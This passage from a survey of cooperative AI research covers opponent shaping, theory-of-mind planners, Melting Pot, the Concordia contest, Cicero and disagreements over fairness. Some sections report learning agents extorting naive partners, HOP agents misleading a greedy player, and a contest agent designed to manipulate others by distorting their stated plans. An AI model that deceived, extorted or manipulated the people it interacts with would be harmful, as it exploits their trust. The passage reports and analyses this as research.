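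The method is also sensitive to its settings. The shaping signal can be weak or noisy compared with the ordinary learning signal, and strengthening it can lower performance if the critic or the predicted beliefs are wrong.

### Cooperation or extortion

LOLA is best known for producing cooperation, but its update does not favor fair outcomes. In the example with *x* and *y*, suppose the other agent learns until it reaches its best response. If the focal agent returns every cooperative move, the other learns to always cooperate and both get 3. The other also learns to always cooperate if the focal agent returns only half of its cooperative moves. The focal agent then gets 4 and the other gets 1.5, which is still better than the 1 from mutual defection. A selfish shaper does better with the second strategy, which is a form of extortion.

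Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents trained to shape naive learners learned to extort them. When two of these extortionists then trained against each other in the same game, they became cooperative. An extortionist rewards its partner for cooperating more, so each agent gave the other a reason to cooperate by trying to exploit it.

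Agents trained with both naive learners and other shapers learned to cooperate with the shapers, while a group made up only of shapers remained stuck in mutual defection. Without naive learners, the agents had no chance to discover that their behaviour could change what others learned.

This also explains when LOLA cooperates. When a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, the learner it imagines resembles its real partner, which is itself a shaper and hard to exploit. When it looks many steps ahead, the imagined learner stops resembling the partner and becomes easy to exploit. In the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, two LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead tried to extort each other and both earned little, so a longer look-ahead doesn't by itself make shaping more cooperative.

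Exploitation doesn't always leave the other agent worse off. In a game where players harvest apples and must clean a river to keep them growing, the shaping agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods, because the players fought less and more apples grew.

### Learning about the other during play

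According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), being open to influence can itself support cooperation. The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing who they are facing. In training, half of their opponents are other learning agents, and half follow random fixed strategies. One version, which is close to a theory-of-mind planner, learns to predict the whole interaction, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that turn out best.

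By training against the varied opponents, the agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a match and adapt to it. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extortionists that trained against each other moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier study. Agents trained with the full mix of opponents also ended up cooperating with one another.

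Agents ended up defecting instead if, during training, they met only other learners or were told at the start who their opponent was. An agent that knows who its opponent is doesn't need to adapt during the match, so the other agent has less opportunity to influence it. The cooperation was also not fully stable. With a more standard learning method, pairs of extortionists moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting.

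A planner that infers its opponent's type as it plays is in the same position. Adapting lets it exploit predictable opponents, but it also lets a shaper influence what it infers.

### Exploiters that meet each other

Lee and colleagues ran a tournament in which shapers played different opponents. Their prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs used here, but in their version of Chicken, daring against a driver who yields has a payoff of 4 instead of 5. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the first-named agent's first.

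| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88, 1.08 | 3.91, 0.98 |
| SHAPER and naive learner | 3.53, 1.57 | 3.92, 0.98 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42, 1.35 | 0.06, 0.26 |
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96, 0.90 | 3.51, 1.74 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73, 2.00 | 0.11, 0.30 |
| DUOS and its copy | 2.93 each | 2.92 each |

M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners. They exploited such learners in both games, but against each other, they mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and crashed in almost every round of Chicken. In Chicken, the naive learner finished second of seven, ahead of both, because it gave way.

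By the end of its prisoner's dilemma matches with DUOS, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS was cooperating in only 16%. The learner's average payoff was 0.90, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. With DUOS's strategy frozen after the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the learner's cooperation depended on how DUOS kept changing its strategy.

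By contrast, DUOS cooperated almost completely with a copy of itself, but its training had directly encouraged this. In the 40% of training matches that DUOS played against its copy, the researchers credited each player with the average of both payoffs, equivalent to a λ of 0.5. The result shows that one rule can exploit some partners and cooperate with others, but not that selfish training alone would lead to both.

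A learner could also protect itself by refusing unequal terms. In the example with *x* and *y*, suppose the other agent cooperates only if the focal agent returns at least 90% of its cooperative moves. The focal agent then does best by returning exactly 90%, which gives it 3.2 and the other agent 2.7. While they disagree, both get 1. By refusing, the other agent gets 0.5 less per round than it would by giving in, while the focal agent, which is trying to extort it, gets 3 less. A naive learner can't keep refusing like this, because it always takes the step that raises its payoff now.

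## How cooperative AI research treats mixed-motive games

Some agents want to cooperate but refuse unequal terms. How such agents can reach agreement is a central question in cooperative AI, which studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed the field's name and set out a research agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020).

### Why mixed motives are central

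The agenda distinguishes cooperative AI from AI alignment, which concerns getting a machine to do what a person wants. Cooperative AI research takes everyone's preferences as given and studies how several parties, whose interests all count, can do well together. Even if each of two companies had a negotiating program that represented it perfectly, the programs could still fail to agree on a price that would benefit both.

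Most conceivable games leave room for joint gains. Dafoe and colleagues consider the 144 games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. (Brams counts 78 because he treats two games as the same if they differ only in which player is which.) The players' rankings are exactly opposed in only six games and identical in another six, so the remaining 132 are mixed-motive games. This count doesn't measure how often each kind of game occurs, but Dafoe and colleagues think that pure conflict is rare in real life too, partly because adding a third player usually gives two of the players something to gain by joining forces.

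Machine learning had concentrated more on pure conflict than other fields had. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by the kind of game they studied. In machine learning papers, 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. Two-player zero-sum games attract researchers because their equilibrium strategies come with a guarantee, but they give agents no chance to learn about trust or promises.

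The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in the field, has since paid more attention to what could go wrong. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide the ways groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is cooperation at the expense of others, so the field doesn't assume that more cooperation is always better.

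### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They use small games to show why each may be needed.

Understanding is enough for cooperation when the only obstacle is that one agent doesn't know what the other wants. Suppose two researchers are choosing between topics C and D. The second prefers C whatever happens, while the first only wants them to work on the same topic. The first gets a payoff of 1 if they match, 0 for choosing D alone and −0.1 for choosing C alone, so she should choose C if she is more than about 52% sure that her colleague will. If she knows her colleague's preferences, she can be certain of that choice.

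In the stag hunt, the players can know each other's preferences perfectly and still fail to cooperate. Two hunters get 1 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0, and one who hunts a stag alone gets −1.2. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, but so is each hunting a hare. Communication solves the problem because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag.

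Talk is less useful in Chicken. Both drivers can announce that they will keep going, and each can pretend not to have heard the other. If one driver makes a binding commitment to keep going, the other's only sensible reply is to swerve. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the commitment has to be conditional: "I will cooperate if and only if you do."

Agents often can't make such commitments without institutions. Dafoe and colleagues use that term for anything from an informal norm to a court. An institution might change the payoffs by punishing defectors, or link one encounter to later ones through a reputation system.

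Theory of mind belongs to the first capability, so it can't solve a single round of the prisoner's dilemma by itself.

### A planner for social dilemmas

*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how much it helps to understand other players' goals in games that last many moves. Its planner, HOP, plays with three others and keeps a belief about each one's goal, such as hunting stags or hares. A neural network learns how players with each goal tend to move.

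HOP updates its beliefs on two timescales. During an episode (one complete game), it applies Bayes' rule to each move. Between episodes, it adjusts the belief with which it will start the next one:

new starting belief = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × (1 if the player pursued this goal last time, otherwise 0)

Huang and colleagues set α to 0.95 for unfamiliar players. At that value, an initial 80% belief that a player will hunt stag falls to 48% after ten episodes in which the player hunts hare, and to 4% after 60.

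To choose a move, HOP samples one goal for each other player from its beliefs and runs a Monte Carlo tree search as if those goals were certain. It repeats this five or eight times, depending on the game, averages the results and applies a softmax. Because each search treats the goals as known, the search itself assigns no value to the information a move might reveal about them. HOP also has no model of what the others believe about it. Huang and colleagues call this level-0 theory of mind, but it is closer to first order in the numbering used here, since HOP attributes goals to the other players.

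The researchers used two versions of a stag hunt and one snow-clearing game, all on grids with four players. A stag is worth 10, which the hunters share, but at least two players must hunt it together. A hare is worth 1 and needs only one hunter. One version has a single stag, so only some of the players may be needed. The other has two stags but ends five steps after the first catch. In the snow-clearing game, removing any of the six snowdrifts gives every player 6, but those who remove it lose 4 between them. This is a multiplayer version of Chicken, because each player would prefer that someone else clear the snow.

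When four copies of HOP trained together, they came close to the best possible average in the snow-clearing game, 30 points each. Huang and colleagues then put one HOP agent among three players of a different kind for 2,400 steps and measured its reward over the last 600. They tested several other programs the same way, including LOLA, the shaping method described in the previous section. The table shows some of the results with players that always cooperated or always defected. A score of 1 is the reward of an "oracle" trained at length with the same players, and 0 is the lowest reward among the programs compared.

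| Program | One stag: cooperators | One stag: defectors | Two stags: cooperators | Two stags: defectors | Snow: cooperators | Snow: defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOP | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HOP without goal inference | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Selfish learner | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Learner trained on shared rewards | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

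Across all the kinds of player tested, HOP was the best program, or within the margin of error of the best, in 16 of 18 cases. One of the exceptions was the single-stag game with defectors, who hunt hares. The selfish learner had an advantage there because it had already learned to hunt hares, which is the right choice when the other players do the same. HOP had learned with copies of itself, so it initially expected the others to hunt stags. It corrected this belief but still earned less than the selfish learner.

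The last column is less of a success than it looks, because HOP scored well by learning to clear much of the snow itself. If three players never clear any snow, the fourth does best to clear it all, but it then earns 12 while each of the others earns 36. The planner in the contested apple example also made the best response and got the smaller share. The scores also leave out the first 1,800 steps, so they don't show how much HOP lost while learning who it was playing with.

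### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

HOP's tests measure joint welfare when copies of HOP play together, and its own return when it plays with unfamiliar partners. They don't measure how much a player that set out to exploit HOP could gain.

Melting Pot, a widely used set of test games for multi-agent reinforcement learning, also focuses on unfamiliar partners. It separates a game's rules, called the substrate, from the background population of other players, so researchers can keep the rules the same and test an agent with players it did not train with.

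Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, entered a theory-of-mind agent based on the language model GPT-4 in four Melting Pot games. The agent writes down hypotheses about each player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses them to predict what that player will do next. Each hypothesis has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach 0.7, and a single mistake always takes it back below that threshold. Unlike a Bayesian planner that assumes fixed types, the agent can drop a hypothesis quickly when an opponent changes its strategy. But it also drops a good hypothesis whenever the opponent acts slightly out of character.

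Cross and colleagues compared the agent with three other ways of using the same language model and with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and OPRE. OPRE learns a set of general responses to other players' behaviour.

| Game | Kind of interaction | Scenarios where Hypothetical Minds was best |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors with two players | Zero-sum | 9 of 9 |
| Rock, paper, scissors with eight players | Competitive | 6 of 8 |
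| Cooking in a divided kitchen | Common interest | 3 of 3 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Mixed-motive | 5 of 10 |

The ranking changed with the game. OPRE scored close to zero in two-player rock-paper-scissors and did poorly in the kitchen, but it had the highest average in the prisoner's dilemma. Cross and colleagues point out that fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat can do well in that game without identifying the other player. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent has to predict its opponent's move to win more than it loses.

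The players also had to walk around a map collecting objects that stood for their moves. Hypothetical Minds often crossed the map for an object it could have found nearby, so its lower average in the prisoner's dilemma may reflect poor navigation more than poor social reasoning. It did better than every other method with tit-for-tat partners because it forgave some defections. With partners that defected at first but could be persuaded to cooperate, it defected until they started cooperating, then cooperated too.

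The zero-sum results measure payoff against particular opponents. In the two-player game, the hardest opponent played the best response to the agent's last move, which is a zero-order strategy. An opponent that modelled the agent's hypotheses could have let one of them pass the threshold and then played against it. In one episode of the eight-player game, a minority of players with a different strategy exploited the agent badly enough to lower its average for that scenario. Each result comes from only five episodes.

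### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot's players can't talk. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a contest that used similar principles for language-model agents. In Concordia, agents write what they want to say or do, and a "game master" program decides what happens. The contest, held in 2024, had five settings:

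- merchants haggling over fruit
- friends choosing a pub
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- a reality show in which contestants play games such as Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

All the agents ran on the same model, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so no team could win by paying for a larger one. The 25 teams wrote only the code around the model, such as memory and reasoning instructions. The organisers then tested the agents in versions of the settings that the teams had not seen.

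Each agent played in two modes. In resident mode, most players were copies of the agent and a few were strangers, which tested whether the agents' cooperation could withstand a minority that behaved differently. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others did things.

The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Little can be inferred from these results about what newer and larger models could do. Several teams also said that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so some agents may have been too closely adapted to those.

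The five leading agents and the baseline then played each other. The table shows their Elo ratings, which estimate from past results how likely one player is to beat another. The two columns come from different sets of games, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Agent | Main idea | With the organisers' players | With the other finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Find common ground while protecting its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
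| fluffyagent | Infer how the world and the other agents work | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | Choose the action with the smallest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | Consider each agent's state of mind and avoid risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | Pick a personality to counter the opponents | 1588 | 1433 |

An agent's success with one set of partners was a poor guide to its success with another. MegaMind led the first stage but came last in the final. In the first stage it was only 24 points ahead of taehun_cgcal, the eventual winner, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the time. In the final it was 128 points behind, which corresponds to winning about 32% of the time. Other ways of combining the final's results put MegaMind fourth instead of sixth, but none changed the top three.

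Using theory of mind did not determine how well entries ranked in the contest. One entry that used it, super_agent, came third in the first stage and fourth in the final. Another, which inferred other agents' goals and beliefs from the history of play, came tenth in the first stage.

The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. An agent's own return therefore mostly rose and fell with joint welfare, and a low score doesn't show whether the agent was selfish or bad at negotiating. Some of the unseen scenarios contained uncooperative players, but the published scores don't measure resistance to exploitation separately from general success.

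### Predicting people in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests both cooperation and betrayal. Seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move their armies simultaneously. Their promises aren't binding, and only one player can win outright.

An equilibrium strategy offers little protection here because there are more than two players, and a program that learns only by playing with copies of itself may develop habits that people don't share. Meta's Diplomacy team presented a solution, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). Its planner assumes that players want good results but also tend to move as people usually do. In simplified form, the rule is

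probability of a move ∝ τ(move) × exp(value of the move / λ)

where τ is the probability that a model trained on human games gives the move. If λ is large, the prediction stays close to human habit, and if it is small, the player mostly chooses the best move. Suppose that people attack in some position only 10% of the time, although attacking is worth 1 more than holding. The rule predicts an attack with probability 23% if λ is 1 and 94% if λ is 0.2. If τ gave every move the same probability, the rule would be an ordinary softmax with a precision of 1/λ.

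The value of a move depends on what the other players do, so the planner looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is best given the others', in a modified game that penalizes departures from human habits. Cicero used this method both to predict the other players and to choose its own moves, and a language model then wrote messages to match the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

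A related program, Diplodocus, played a version without conversation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone who played more than two games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later tested Cicero's conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with persuasion and deception, so it seems to have won mainly through tactics. The Diplomacy results are therefore good evidence for combining an equilibrium calculation with a model of people, but weaker evidence that a program can win people's cooperation.

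### When agents disagree about what is fair

Even if a planner predicts its partner perfectly and both want to cooperate, they may not agree on how to share the gains. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that researchers had mostly studied games with one obvious way to cooperate, like the prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate a game without one using two people who want to go to a concert together but have different tastes.

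| Concert game | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents go to hear Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go to hear Stravinsky, each gets 2. Maximising the total payoff therefore favours Bach, while maximising the payoff of whoever is worse off favours Stravinsky. Maximising the product of the two payoffs favours choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both can see. The agents then average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. If one agent maximises the total and the other protects whoever is worse off, they go to different concerts and both get 0, even though neither has tried to exploit the other.

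The problem doesn't arise in the same way in a symmetric game. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach, and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, the solution under every principle that treats the players alike would be a fair coin toss. Impartial principles can also rule out some demands in asymmetric games. In another of the paper's examples, payoffs of 1 and 11 would not rank above payoffs of 15 and 10 under any such principle.

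When agents disagree about what is fair, punishment makes the disagreement worse. Stastny and colleagues studied a form of tit-for-tat that learns a policy to maximise some measure of welfare and punishes partners that depart from it. If two such agents use different measures, each treats the other's attempt to be fair as defection and punishes it. In the experiments, methods that usually lead to cooperation, including LOLA, failed in games that allowed this kind of disagreement.

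The researchers' remedy is an agent that accepts several ideas of fairness and looks for one its partner also accepts. Such agents cooperated significantly more, but other agents can exploit their flexibility. If two flexible agents in the concert game toss a coin, but a flexible agent gives in to one that insists on its favourite, then an agent can get its favourite more often by insisting.

| Choice of design | Flexible | Insists on Stravinsky |
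|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken between the agents' designers. Each designer prefers an agent that insists if the other's agent is flexible, but both designers get nothing if both agents insist. Stastny and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between avoiding exploitation and cooperating with a wide range of partners, and their method doesn't remove it.

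A theory-of-mind planner could include different ideas of fairness among its types and learn which one its partner holds. That would prevent accidental mismatches, but the planner would still have to decide whether to give in. It would also need to distinguish a partner that sincerely holds a principle from one that adopted it because it was advantageous. Designers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a principle beforehand, but Stastny and colleagues are concerned with companies that train their systems separately and release them without consulting each other.

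### Which capabilities to advance

Each of the capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues recommend can also do harm. Understanding what others want helps an agent find their weaknesses. An agent that learns to recognise honest messages also learns how to make dishonest ones convincing. An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Even sincere cooperation can harm outsiders, as when companies agree to keep prices high.

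Huang and colleagues tested HOP in a variant of the stag hunt where one of three players got a larger share of any stag it helped to catch. The other two would get 2 or 2.5 each if they hunted with this greedy player, but 5 each if they hunted without it. They moved towards each other, then went back and forth until the greedy player misjudged where they were heading, and caught a stag without it. The researchers call this an "alliance of the disadvantaged". The two players cooperated by misleading the third, though nobody had programmed them to deceive. In the Concordia contest, one team intended its agent to manipulate others by repeating their stated plans back to them in altered form.

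Dafoe and colleagues reply that large increases in cooperative ability are probably beneficial overall if many agents share them. In most cases, they expect the direct benefits of cooperation to those who take part to exceed its side effects on outsiders. They also argue that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither gains an advantage, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. Finally, they argue that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller groups that lived by exploiting others.

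The second argument depends on what happens when two coercive agents meet. When the two exploitative programs in Lee and colleagues' tournament met in Chicken, their abilities cancelled out, since neither won, but both ended up with almost nothing. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion they rely on deterrence, citing nuclear powers that have moderated their aggression towards each other. Deterrence requires each side to see the danger in time, which the two programs in the tournament had never learned to do. The argument also assumes that abilities spread evenly, but a naive learner has no ability to cancel a skilled shaper's advantage.

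Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers could prioritise capabilities that favour cooperation over coercion. They suggest contracts that need everyone's consent, which are harder to use as threats than one-sided commitments. Another candidate is technology that lets agents prove they are telling the truth. Ordinary conversation may also qualify, because an agent that keeps being misled can stop listening. Better opponent models are a doubtful choice by this standard, because an agent can't easily stop others from predicting it, whereas it can ignore a message or refuse to sign a contract.
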